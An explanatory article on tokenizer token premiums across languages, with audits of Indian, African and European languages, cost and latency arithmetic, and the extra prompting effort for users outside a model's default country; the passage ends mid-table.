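# Extra token costs and prompting effort for users outside a language model's default

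## How text becomes tokens, and who the default user is

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in and produces text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, a piece of one, or a single byte. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Companies that sell programmers access to models generally charge by the token. The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so people who write in languages that need more tokens pay more for the same content. A language's token premium is the number of tokens needed for a text in that language divided by the number needed for the same content in English, using the same tokenizer.

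What people leave out of their questions also creates extra work for some of them. Hardly anyone who types a question into a chatbot mentions which country they live in, but the answer will still suit some countries better than others. Users in the other countries have to supply the missing facts, or notice the mistake and ask again.

### Building the vocabulary

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give two reasons why whole words don't work as tokens. Chinese, Japanese and Thai put no spaces between words, so it is unclear where one ends. And no list of words is ever complete, because a larger collection of text always contains new ones. Single characters avoid both problems but produce very long sequences, so the usual compromise is byte-pair encoding.

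Philip Gage published the method in 1994 as a way of compressing data. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words kept running into words they lacked, German compounds among them. Their version started from characters. OpenAI's GPT-2 started from bytes in 2019, and most tokenizers since have done the same. The procedure is short:

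1. Take a pile of training text and a vocabulary that holds only single bytes.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring symbols in the text.
3. Merge the most frequent pair into one new symbol and add it to the vocabulary.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the vocabulary reaches the size chosen beforehand.

Jurafsky and Martin run byte-pair encoding on a corpus of six words: *set new new renew reset renew*. The corpus has seven distinct symbols (␣, e, n, r, s, t, w), where ␣ is the space in front of a word. The symbols are basic Latin characters, so each is one byte. Merges never cross from one word into the next. The pair n–e appears four times, once in each *new* and *renew*. The pair e–w also appears four times, so the algorithm has to break the tie. Here it merges n–e, adds *ne* as the eighth vocabulary entry, and counts the pairs again.

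| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new |
| 3 | ␣ + r | 3 | ␣r |
| 4 | ␣r + e | 3 | ␣re |
| 5 | ␣ + new | 2 | ␣new |
| 6 | ␣re + new | 2 | ␣renew |
| 7 | s + e | 2 | se |
| 8 | se + t | 2 | set |

Eight merges reduce the corpus from 29 symbols to seven tokens. *Renew*, which occurs twice, is now a single token, while *reset*, which occurs once, is still split into ␣re and set.

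The tokenizer splits new text by applying the merges in the order it learned them. How often a word appears in the new text doesn't affect how it is split. *Renew* again becomes a single token. *Newest* becomes four (␣new, e, s, t), and *west*, though shorter, becomes five because none of the eight merges applies to it. *West* takes more tokens than *renew* because it wasn't in the training text, not because it is harder to write.

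Real vocabularies work the same way on a larger scale. GPT-4's has about 100,000 entries, and the one OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o has about 200,000. At that size, most English words have their own entry. Fewer words in other languages do, because the training text is overwhelmingly English and most merges therefore combine English pairs. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-6.1, *meeting* is one token, while its Swedish translation, *mötet*, is two, *mö* and *tet* (Silfverström, 2026, *The Nordic token tax*). In a Spanish recipe that Jurafsky and Martin use as an example, *hondo* ("deep") splits into *h* and *ondo*. Both are everyday words in their own languages, but they were rare in the text used to build the vocabulary.

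### Scripts that start from more bytes

Swedish and Spanish share most of their alphabet with English. Many other scripts are at a disadvantage because computers use more bytes to store each character. UTF-8, the encoding used for nearly all text on the web, gives one byte to each basic Latin letter, two to a Cyrillic, Arabic or Hebrew letter, and three to a character in Chinese, Thai or Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Many emoji take four. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call this number the encoding floor, meaning the number of symbols one character takes when no learned merge covers it.

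The Hindi word नया ("new") has three characters in Unicode, the standard that numbers the world's characters: two consonants and a vowel sign. Each takes three bytes, so a tokenizer that has learned no merges for Devanagari turns the word into nine tokens. It needs two merges to reduce just one of those characters to a single token before it can start joining characters into words. All of these merges compete with English pairs for places on the merge list.

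Tokenizers vary greatly in how much they merge text into longer tokens. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes for Indian scripts. If a tokenizer has no merges for a script, each character takes three or more tokens. If its vocabulary holds characters and fragments of words, a word takes roughly two or three tokens. If it holds whole words, a common word takes one or two. Tekken, a tokenizer from the French company Mistral, has about 131,000 entries, none from the script of Odia, an official language of the Indian state of Odisha. It splits a 37-character Odia sentence into 99 tokens, while Shravan's own tokenizer, with a vocabulary of the same size, needs 21.

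A language whose characters take three bytes each can still need few tokens. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) gives token counts for one sentence, a request for a train ticket to Tokyo, in seven languages. In OpenAI's 200,000-entry vocabulary, the English version takes 13 tokens and the Chinese 12, even though the Chinese is 39 bytes long. (The Chinese version omits "please", as a native speaker would, which makes it slightly shorter.) Russian needs only two bytes per letter, yet GPT-4's older tokenizer used 28 tokens for the Russian sentence and 15 for the Chinese. The newer tokenizer uses 14 for the Russian. One sentence is weak evidence about a whole language, but it shows that byte count alone doesn't determine token count. Chinese probably does so well because there is so much Chinese text online that its common characters got their own vocabulary entries.

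### What a token count decides

Three things follow directly from the number of tokens: the price, the wait, and how much text fits.

Sellers bill the tokens a user sends (input) and the tokens the model writes (output) separately, and output costs more. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens at the standard rate. Leaving aside discounts for repeated input, the charge for one exchange is

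cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price).

Suppose a question with some pasted text takes 500 tokens in English and the answer takes 300. The question costs 0.4 cents and the answer 1.2 cents, for a total of 1.6 cents. In a language with a token premium of 1.5, both counts rise by half, so the same exchange costs 2.4 cents. The difference is too small to notice on a single question, but a business that handles a million of them pays $24,000 instead of $16,000.

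Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, state that when the price per token is the same, the token premium multiplies the cost by the same factor. This holds exactly only if the whole exchange is in the user's language. Many products put a fixed block of English instructions before every conversation, and the premium does not apply to that block.

The wait depends mostly on the output, because a model writes one token at a time. Microsoft gives the formula for its own service:

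total time = time to first token + (time between tokens × tokens generated).

If a model takes half a second to produce the first token and a fiftieth of a second for each one after that (invented but plausible figures), a 300-token answer takes 6.5 seconds. At a premium of 1.5, the same answer is 450 tokens long and takes 9.5 seconds. OpenAI's *Latency optimization* offers the rule of thumb that halving the output tokens may cut the wait by about half. A longer prompt also adds some time, since the model has to process all of it before it can begin to answer.

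A model can take only so many tokens into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines this limit, the context window, to include the response the model is still writing. Windows have become large, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one of a million tokens. But the amount of content a window holds is inversely proportional to a language's premium, so at a premium of 2 it holds half as much. In the extreme case of Shan, a language of Myanmar, Kim and Jung calculate that a 128,000-token window under GPT-4's tokenizer holds only as much content as about 8,500 tokens of English. Speakers of a high-premium language may therefore have to split up a long contract that an English speaker could paste in whole.

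### The default user

None of this depends on what the text is about. The other burden does.

When someone asks a chatbot "When is my tax return due?", the right answer depends on the country. If the model replies "15 April", that is right for most people in the United States. But a self-employed person in Britain who files online has until 31 January, and would be more than ten weeks late if they trusted the reply and filed on 15 April. To get the right date, they would have to name their country in the question, which most Americans can leave out.

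The default user is the user whose language, country and customs a model's answers fit when the prompt does not state them. The term describes the answers, so it need not correspond to a real person or a deliberate choice, and the default user can differ between models and between subjects. Identifying the default user takes experiments. The British example also shows that a person can write perfect English, need no extra tokens, and still fall outside the default.

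Instead of guessing, a model could ask which country the user means, which adds a turn for everyone, Americans included, or it could list the deadlines for several countries, which makes the answer longer for everyone. Either would spread the burden more evenly. When the model assumes the default country, users from elsewhere must add words to get an answer that fits them as well as the default user's answer fits without them, and those extra words are the context cost.

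### Two burdens that multiply

The token premium is the extra tokens some users need to express the same content, while the context cost is the extra content some users must supply to get an answer of the same quality. They are easy to confuse because both make prompts longer, but they call for different measurements and probably different remedies. For example, even if a tokenizer treated all languages equally, the British taxpayer would still have to tell the model that the question is about UK tax.

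When a user has to add context and also writes in a language with a token premium, the two effects multiply. If the question takes *n* tokens in English, the added context takes *k*, and the user's language has a premium of *π*, the prompt takes *π*(*n* + *k*) tokens. For example, if the tax question takes seven tokens and a sentence about country and employment takes seven more, a user with a premium of 1.5 sends 21 tokens, while the default user sends seven.

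That threefold ratio adds little money, since seven extra input tokens cost less than a hundredth of a cent at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices. Leaving them out can cost more. If a user doesn't think to add them, gets a 300-token answer for the wrong country, and has to ask again, the wasted answer alone costs about two hundred times as much as the missing sentence. A user who doesn't notice the mistake is worse off. Most of the extra burden is the effort of knowing what to say, spotting an answer that doesn't fit, and correcting it, none of which appears on a bill.

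A user's language may also raise token costs while reducing prompting effort. A question in Swedish is a strong hint that the person asking lives in Sweden, so a Swede might use more tokens per sentence but need fewer sentences. English, Spanish and Arabic give a much weaker hint because each is spoken in many countries.

They also arise at different stages of building a model. The developer first builds the vocabulary, then pretrains the model to predict the next token across an enormous quantity of text. Alignment training follows, in which developers shape the model's behaviour with human preferences, example answers or written principles. This training adjusts the numbers inside the model but not the tokenizer's list of merges, so it cannot be why an Odia sentence takes 99 tokens.

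Developers often reuse an older model's vocabulary in a new one. Arimbur and colleagues found that the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a recent Chinese model, has the same vocabulary and merges as that of the older DeepSeek-V3 and differs only in some added special tokens. They also found that Sarvam-M, from an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages, gives exactly the same token counts as Mistral-Nemo. Sarvam-M uses Mistral-Nemo's tokenizer, Tekken, which has no Odia entries.

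The number of tokens a given sentence takes is fixed before alignment training, but that training can still change a user's bill, in any language, by making answers longer or shorter. The extra effort of supplying context could come from the pretraining text, the preferences used in alignment training, or the instructions a company adds once the model is finished.

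## Counting tokens in parallel texts

To measure a language's token premium, researchers need the same content in that language and in English. They usually use parallel text, a set of sentences that professional translators have put into many languages. A Hindi newspaper and an English one cover different stories at different lengths, so the difference in their token counts would mostly reflect the stories rather than the languages. FLORES-200, the collection used in most recent audits, has 2,009 sentences, each with its English counterpart.

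No language model has to run. The researcher passes both versions through a tokenizer and compares the totals:

premium of language L = (tokens in all the sentences in L) ÷ (tokens in all the same sentences in English).

Adding the token counts before dividing matters because bills depend on total tokens. Suppose a greeting takes 5 tokens in English and 15 in translation, while a long sentence takes 45 and 60. The totals are 50 and 75, so the premium is 1.5. Averaging the two ratios (3 and 1.33) would give about 2.2, because the greeting would count as much as the long sentence.

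A tokenizer always splits the same text in the same way, but the token count can change with a different text or translator. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, used one tokenizer on two independent Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found premiums of 1.22 and 1.15. Differences of a few percent between audits therefore mean little.

### The first audits, and the extremes today

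Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and colleagues (2023) made the problem widely known with their audit, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*. They found that GPT-4's tokenizer used about 1.6 times as many tokens for a text in Italian as for the same text in English, and 2.6 times as many for Bulgarian. The largest gap they found, which later audits still quote, was about fifteenfold.

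In September 2026 CLEAR, an alliance of researchers who study language fairness in AI, published token counts for 200 languages. On one model, the language that needed the most tokens took 17 times as many as the one that needed the fewest. IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays this figure from an article in Rest of World. The 2023 and 2026 studies cover different tokenizers, so the difference between 15 and 17 times isn't evidence that the gap grew, but newer vocabularies haven't closed it.

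IT之家 reports that, among the 20 most used languages on the internet, the language that needs the most tokens needs 1.5 to 5 times as many as the language that needs the fewest. The range presumably covers different models. Other press accounts give different figures for these 20 languages, so the range is best treated as approximate. It measures the gap with English only when English needs the fewest tokens of the 20, which isn't true on every tokenizer. On DeepSeek-V3's, Câmara measured Chinese at 0.84 of the English count.

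Between the extremes, a great deal has changed since 2023. The clearest record of that is for India.

### India's languages on nine tokenizers

In November 2026, Arimbur and colleagues at the Mumbai company Havon AI ran the FLORES-200 texts for every Indian language in the collection through nine public tokenizers. The texts cover 25 pairs of language and script, since Kashmiri appears in both Arabic and Devanagari. FLORES-200 lacks three of India's official languages (Bodo, Dogri and Konkani). The team has built its own tokenizer, so it has some interest in showing that the others do badly, but it left that tokenizer out of this comparison and released the code and raw counts.

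The table gives some of their premiums. GPT-5 has the same vocabulary as GPT-4o, so the GPT-4o column applies to it too. Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B come from Sarvam AI, an Indian developer.

| Language (script) | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (Devanagari) | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Urdu (Arabic) | 4.36 | 2.37 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
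| Bengali (Bengali) | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Mizo (Latin) | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.87 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 1.78 |
| Marathi (Devanagari) | 5.04 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Tamil (Tamil) | 7.63 | 3.07 | 2.18 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi (Gurmukhi) | 7.92 | 4.48 | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Odia (Odia) | 12.48 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
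| Median of all 25 | 4.98 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.53 |

The ratio of Hindi to English tokens for the same text fell by two thirds between GPT-4's tokenizer and GPT-4o's. GPT-4's tokenizer used roughly one token per character for Devanagari text, so it split most words into individual characters. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, an average English sentence from FLORES-200 takes 26 tokens, and its translation takes about 41 in Hindi and 47 in Marathi.

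In Odia it takes 131 tokens, and in Santali 358. Santali, a language of eastern India with its own alphabet, is the only one of the 25 languages that needs more tokens with OpenAI's new vocabulary than with the old one. Odia needs fewer than before, but still almost three times as many as Bengali, the language of the neighboring state. On GPT-4o's tokenizer, all 25 languages need more tokens than English, and eight need at least twice as many.

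A median can hide a lot here. Mistral-Nemo's median of 2.26 looks respectable, and for 23 of the 25 pairs its premium is between 1.76 and 3.25. For the remaining two, Odia and Santali, it is above 12. Sarvam-1 has the lowest median in the table and needs about seven times the English count for anything in Arabic script. Sarvam-30B is the even one. Its highest premium is 2.50, for Meitei, and no other tokenizer in the audit stays below 2.6 throughout. (Its larger sibling, Sarvam-105B, shares the same tokenizer file.)

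Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, so it avoids the extra bytes that Devanagari or Odia characters need, yet its premium is close to 2 on all nine tokenizers. Asturian, a small Romance language of northern Spain, seems to do better. According to IT之家, the CLEAR researchers found that it benefits from its Latin letters and from its resemblance to Italian and other Romance languages that are well represented online. Mizo has no relatives that are well represented online.

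Arimbur and colleagues recalculated every premium on 1,000 random resamples of the sentences, and 95% of the results stayed within 0.13 of the published value. Another 2,009 sentences of the same kind would therefore give nearly the same table, but chat messages might not. The team wanted to include a collection of conversations in Indian languages but left it out because it was available only to people with an account who had accepted its terms. Short everyday sentences can also make the premium look too small. One Marathi sentence about going to the market takes just six tokens, but Marathi needs 82% more tokens than English across all 2,009 sentences.

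### Typing Hindi in Latin letters

Many people in India type Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari and mix in English words, a style known as Hinglish. Arimbur and colleagues measured its token premium over English on 13,732 social media posts with human translations. The premium was 1.36 on GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.28 on GPT-4o's, far below the figures for Devanagari on the older tokenizer. Some of the remaining premium arises because the Hinglish posts contain 8% more words than their translations.

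Those posts differ from the FLORES sentences in subject and style as well as alphabet, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of script. Dakshina allows a cleaner test, because native speakers respelled about 10,000 Wikipedia strings per language in Latin letters, changing the script but not the words. The Latin spelling of Hindi took 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari on GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.08 times as many on GPT-4o's, 1.23 on Sarvam-30B's and 1.76 on Sarvam-1's.

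Writing Hindi in Latin letters saved 60% of tokens in 2023. It now takes slightly more tokens than the native script on OpenAI's newer vocabulary, and the increase is larger on a tokenizer that an Indian company built for Indian languages. Punjabi is an exception on GPT-4o's tokenizer, where Latin spelling still saves 30%. Dakshina's strings are careful, formal text, and spelling in hurried messages is less regular, which may well change the result.

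### Which English count to divide by

Sarvam-1's premium for Marathi is only 1.07, partly because the premium is divided by the English token count, and Sarvam-1 needs 17% more tokens for English than GPT-4o's tokenizer does. Per FLORES sentence, Sarvam-1 uses about 30.5 tokens in English and 32.6 in Marathi, while Sarvam-30B uses about 26.4 in English and 36.8 in Marathi.

Arimbur and colleagues therefore also divided every count by a common baseline, GPT-4o's count for the English sentences. This gave Sarvam-1 a ratio of 1.25 for Marathi, compared with 1.41 for Sarvam-30B, and gave both 1.33 for Hindi. Sarvam-1 had the lowest premium for 17 of the 25 pairs when each tokenizer's counts were divided by its own English count. With the common baseline, its ratio is lower than Sarvam-30B's for only seven pairs, by at most 0.16.

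A Marathi speaker can use the premium over the same tokenizer's English to see how much more they pay than an English speaker who uses the same model. To find out which tokenizer would cut their text into the fewest tokens, they need the common baseline.

Câmara's study has this problem. It covers 27 articles of the Declaration in 31 languages, using seven tokenizers from 2023 and 2024. One of them is from Tucano, a Brazilian model with a vocabulary built from Portuguese. Câmara concludes that this vocabulary is cheaper than each of the other six for 11 of 13 Global South languages that use the Latin alphabet. For Guarani, a language of Paraguay and its neighbours, the premium is 1.61 on Tucano's tokenizer and 2.11 on GPT-4o's, which Câmara presents as a saving of about 24%.

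But each premium is relative to the tokenizer's own English count, and Tucano's tokenizer is bad at English. It uses over 50% more tokens for the English Declaration than for the Portuguese one. Tucano uses fewer tokens for Guarani than GPT-4o only if its English count is less than 31% above GPT-4o's. If the two tokenizers are equally good at Portuguese, an assumption that seems to favor neither, Tucano's English count is about 80% higher, and Guarani takes more tokens on Tucano's tokenizer than on GPT-4o's. Câmara has released the raw counts, so anyone can check this with a single division. Until someone does, there is little support for the finding that Portuguese vocabularies help speakers of Guarani or Quechua.

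Some tokenizers replace text they can't handle with a single "unknown" token. Tucano's does this to as much as half of a text in some scripts, which makes the count misleadingly low because most of the content is missing. Câmara noticed this and left those cells blank. The other six tokenizers fall back to bytes, so they lose no text.

### Tokens per word are not tokens per meaning

*The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026), the largest recent audit of African languages, covers 20 languages and 11 tokenizers, chiefly on an updated version of FLORES-200. Its measure resembles the token premium but is not the same. On GPT-5's tokenizer, the median figure is 1.88 times English. Amharic, written in the Ethiopic script, comes to 7.36, and text in N'Ko, an alphabet for Bambara and related West African languages, comes to 8.92. The Amharic figure is much lower on other tokenizers, including Google's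 Gemma 4 (2.47) and Meta's Llama 4 (3.05). The N'Ko figure stays between about 8.6 and 8.9 on nearly all the tokenizers, but falls to 5.96 on Alibaba's Qwen 3.

These are ratios of fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Somide divides the tokens in each language by the words in that language, does the same for English, and compares the two. The relation to the token premium is

fertility ratio = token premium × (words in the English text ÷ words in the translation).

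The two agree only if the translation has as many words as the original. Zulu translations of English texts have fewer, because one Zulu word can express what takes several words in English. For example, *ngiyakuthanda* means "I love you".

Somide reports 1.22 tokens per word for English and 2.75 for Zulu on GPT-5's tokenizer. At those rates, a 100-word English text takes 122 tokens. If its Zulu translation has 72 words, the translation takes 72 × 2.75 = 198 tokens.

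| | Words | Tokens | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 122 | 1.22 |
| Zulu | 72 | 198 | 2.75 |
| Zulu ÷ English | 0.72 | 1.62 | 2.25 |

A Zulu speaker pays 1.62 times as much as an English speaker for this text. The fertility ratio is 2.25 (Somide's figure, calculated before rounding, is 2.26). The 72-word count is an assumption, and it gives the same premium that Câmara found for Zulu by counting total tokens in the Declaration with the same vocabulary.

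The mistake affects everything Somide derives from the ratio, including the dollar estimates. Somide sets out to price the content of 1,000 English words but multiplies each language's fertility by 1,000, which gives 2,750 tokens for Zulu. That is the right count for 1,000 Zulu words, but under the assumption above, those words would carry as much content as nearly 1,400 English ones. The content of 1,000 English words would take 1,980 tokens in Zulu. Somide also correctly calculates that a context window holds 44% as many Zulu words as English words, but measured by content, the share would be about 62%.

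For languages with many short words, the number of tokens per word instead understates their cost. The table compares Somide's ratios with Câmara's premiums for nine languages, all measured with the vocabulary that GPT-4o and GPT-5 share.

| Language | Ratio of tokens per word, FLORES (Somide) | Ratio of total tokens, Declaration (Câmara) |
|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 7.36 | 6.76 |
| Zulu | 2.26 | 1.62 |
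| Kinyarwanda | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Swahili | 1.54 | 1.42 |
| Lingala | 1.48 | 1.66 |
| Wolof | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Igbo | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| Hausa | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Yoruba | 1.85 | 3.14 |

The columns use different texts as well as different measures, so not every gap comes from word counts. Languages with total token counts for both texts give a rough check on the effect of the text. Hindi's premium is 1.57 on FLORES-200 and 1.53 on the Declaration, and Bengali's is 1.72 and 1.69. Tamil's differs more, at 1.98 and 2.31. A change of text can therefore shift a premium by about 15%, which is too little to explain Zulu's drop from 2.26 to 1.62 or Hausa's rise from 1.35 to 2.15.

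The published figures disagree most on Nigerian Pidgin. In a collection of news stories, Somide puts it at 1.03, barely above English, and attributes this to its largely English vocabulary. On the Declaration, Câmara gets 2.13. If the Pidgin translation uses many more words than the English original, a tokens-per-word measure would not reflect the extra length. Spelling may also differ between the two Pidgin texts, and the published figures don't separate these causes.

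Somide acknowledges that word counts can distort the results for languages such as Kinyarwanda and Xhosa, and reports characters per token and bytes per token as a safeguard. These measures don't fix the problem, because translations also differ in their number of characters. Somide already has the token totals for parallel sentences, so dividing one language's total by the other's gives the premium without counting words.

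The paper's evidence that its ratios are stable is also weaker than it seems. The ratios correlate at 0.9998 between FLORES and a second collection, SIB-200. But SIB-200 is built from FLORES, so this largely compares the sentences with themselves, and a few huge values such as N'Ko's would pull the correlation towards 1 in any case. The news collection is a better test, and it gives a correlation of 0.998 over 12 languages, although Yoruba's ratio rises from 1.85 to 2.05. The audit does establish that African languages in Latin script have moderately high ratios on most tokenizers, and that Ethiopic and N'Ko text has much higher ones.

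Somide took the method from Ovcharov's 2026 audit of 25 European languages and ten models, which found about 1.2 tokens per word for English and 3.1 for Greek and Maltese. The Greek figure is roughly 2.5 times the English one, but this is also a fertility ratio, so it doesn't measure how much more a Greek speaker pays.

### Two ways to store the same letter

Câmara's premiums for Vietnamese (3.56) and Yoruba (3.14) with the GPT-4o vocabulary look wrong at first sight. Vietnamese uses Latin letters and has a large presence online, yet its premium is more than twice Hindi's. A technical cause is more likely than bias. Câmara declares a conflict of interest as the founder and head of LUA Vision, which develops competing language models, but the texts and tokenizers are public, and bias would be a strange explanation for two languages out of 31.

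Computers can store an accented letter in two ways that look identical on screen. The Vietnamese ế can be a single character, which takes three bytes in UTF-8, or a plain *e* followed by two separate accent marks, which together with the *e* take five. Unicode normalization converts text to one consistent form. The standard form NFC joins letters and accents wherever a joined character exists, and NFD separates them. A tokenizer learns its merges from whichever form is common in its training text, which for Vietnamese is the joined one. If it receives the separated form, its merges for whole Vietnamese syllables don't apply, and it splits the text into small pieces.

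Somide converted all text to NFC before counting. Câmara describes no such step, but says that the source of the texts, the UDHR in Unicode project, supplies "normalized XML", which could refer to the layout of the files.

For Vietnamese, the pattern across tokenizers fits this explanation well. Five of the six with usable counts give premiums between 3.56 and 4.45, while the sixth, Qwen 2.5, gives 1.47. Qwen 2.5 has a much smaller lead, if any, in most other languages, and its premium for Hindi is among the highest. Its tokenizer converts input to NFC before splitting it, so separated accents wouldn't raise its token count. This evidence is circumstantial, because Qwen's vocabulary might just contain more Vietnamese, and no published recount shows which explanation is right. Converting the file to NFC and recounting the tokens would test this in a few minutes.

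Yoruba fits this pattern less well. Its premium is 4.24 with Qwen 2.5's tokenizer, only slightly lower than 4.49 with DeepSeek-V3's and 4.63 with GPT-4's. One reason could be that Yoruba puts tone marks on letters that already have a dot below, as in ẹ́, and Unicode has no single character for that combination. NFC still leaves the tone mark separate, so normalization could account for only part of the premium.

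Yoruba's short words must also contribute, and so may the choice of text, since writers often leave out some or all of the tone marks and a formal document is more likely to have them. Câmara cites a third measurement, by Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), who counted tokens in lessons on the programming language Python. Using the same vocabulary, they found 2.37 for Yoruba and 1.56 for Bengali. Bengali's figure varies little from one text to the next (1.56, 1.69 and 1.72), but Yoruba's varies more. The evidence so far only places Yoruba's figure somewhere between 2 and 3, and the Vietnamese figure of 3.56 is better left unused until someone repeats the count.

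### Models whose tokenizers are secret

All the audits above require access to the tokenizer. OpenAI publishes the vocabularies of GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, and DeepSeek, Mistral, Qwen and Sarvam publish theirs. The tokenizers for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are available to people who request access. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini have no public tokenizer, so Arimbur and colleagues left out both, though they are among the most widely used model families.

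A company that charges by the token has to tell its customers how many tokens they used, so a researcher can send the same sentence in English and in Swedish and divide the Swedish count by the English one. Anthropic and Google also run services that count tokens without generating an answer. The counts are enough to calculate a premium, but they don't show where the tokenizer splits words, so researchers learn little from them about why a language is expensive.

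Billed token counts can understate the premium for short messages because they may include a few tokens that mark the start and end of the message. If these markers add ten tokens, a Hindi sentence of 41 tokens and its English version of 26 would be counted as 51 and 36, and the premium would fall from 1.58 to 1.42. The distortion almost disappears in a text of several hundred tokens, and a researcher can also measure the markers separately and subtract them.

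In November 2026, Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, compared the billed token counts for 3,000 sentences in English, Swedish, Norwegian, Danish and Finnish on twelve models from nine developers. On every model, each of the four Nordic languages took more tokens than English. Swedish took 32% to 68% more, depending on the model, and Finnish took up to 100% more. These languages are spoken in rich countries, have a lot of text online and use alphabets close to that of English, so needing at least a third more tokens seems to be normal even under good conditions.

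For Claude alone, Sobol (2026), in *How much more you pay for non-English prompts*, used Anthropic's counting service on three texts in fourteen European languages. Google Translate produced the translations, and Sobol calls the exercise informal. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 gave identical counts. The results for two of the texts, a technical prompt about web design and the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, are far apart:

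| Language | Technical prompt | *Alice* |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 1.62 | 1.15 |
| French | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| Spanish | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| German | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Ukrainian | 1.84 | 1.54 |
| Finnish | 2.03 | 1.62 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.16 |

The technical prompt had the higher premiums in all thirteen languages, although Sobol had expected the reverse because its abbreviations stay the same in every language. Perhaps the English technical terms are so common in training text that most have their own vocabulary entries, while their translations don't. A German user of Claude pays 45% more for one text and 90% more for the other. Ovcharov and Somide both report that the type of text hardly matters, but they mainly compared whether languages keep their relative positions. Those positions are fairly stable in Sobol's data too, with Greek the most expensive language for both texts and Finnish second,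 even though the amount a person pays depends on the text.

In these counts, French takes between about a fifth and over half more tokens than English, depending on the text and the tokenizer. On the Declaration, Câmara finds a French-to-English token ratio of 1.58 with GPT-4's tokenizer and 1.32 with GPT-4o's. Sobol finds ratios of 1.56 and 1.22 for two texts on Claude.

The English baseline also differs between tokenizers. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a July 2026 post from a company that sells an AI website builder, compared the closed tokenizers with OpenAI's. A file of TypeScript, a programming language, took 681 tokens on GPT-5's tokenizer, 788 on Gemini 3 Flash's and 1,178 on Claude's newest. The gap was smaller for English prose, which took about 1.4 times as many tokens on Claude as on GPT-5. The French *Alice* takes 1.22 times as many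 tokens as the English on Claude. If Opus 5 uses the tokenizer that Playcode measured, the French text takes roughly 1.7 times as many tokens as English prose of the same length would take on GPT-5.

Claude's previous tokenizer split that TypeScript file into 898 tokens, so the newer one raised the count by 31%. A change like this can raise everyone's bill without changing any language's premium over English, because the English count rises too.

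## Experiments that show what causes the premium and what lowers it

An audit can show that Odia takes almost three times as many tokens as Bengali on GPT-4o's tokenizer, but not why, because the languages differ in script, grammar and amount of training text all at once. To find the cause, researchers train tokenizers that differ in only one respect and compare their token counts. Training a tokenizer takes far less compute than training a language model, so several of these experiments only count tokens and don't test whether a model would do better with the new tokenizer.

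### One tokenizer per language

In *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the premium comes entirely from training tokenizers on mostly English text. If it does, a tokenizer trained only on Burmese should handle Burmese about as well as one trained only on English handles English. They trained about 7,000 tokenizers for 97 languages, each on a single language. For the main comparison, they used 300 MB of text per language, which was all they had for the language with the least. They counted the tokens each tokenizer needed for the FLORES-200 sentences in its own language.

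Even with equal amounts of text and equal vocabulary sizes, token counts still varied widely across languages, and English had one of the lowest. Changing the algorithm didn't help much either. Byte-pair encoding gave slightly lower counts than its main rival, Unigram, which starts with a large vocabulary and removes entries, but counts varied widely with both. Giving more training text to languages that need more bytes for the same content had no detectable effect.

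Arnett and colleagues next looked for properties that correlate with high token counts. At a vocabulary of 65,536 entries, overlap between a tokenizer's vocabulary and the test sentences explained 24% of the variation between languages. Average token length explained 17%, and the share of spaces in the text, which is high in languages with many short words, explained 16%. Because these properties are related, together they explained only 30%. Script and the number of distinct speech sounds explained less.

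Correlations like these can mislead, so the team also ran an experiment. For seven languages with very high token counts, including Burmese, Khmer and Maltese, they retrained the tokenizers on translations with the same content as English text. The counts fell by about 1%. They conclude that similarity between training and test text hardly matters, but the new training text didn't raise their measure of similarity by a statistically significant amount, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of similarity.

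Vocabulary size gave a clearer result. A larger vocabulary lowered the counts for everyone but did not significantly reduce the variance between languages. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that each doubling of the vocabulary cuts a language's count by 10%:

| Vocabulary entries | Tokens in language A | Tokens in language B |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 50,000 | 61,700 |
| 64,000 | 45,000 | 55,500 |
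| 128,000 | 40,500 | 50,000 |

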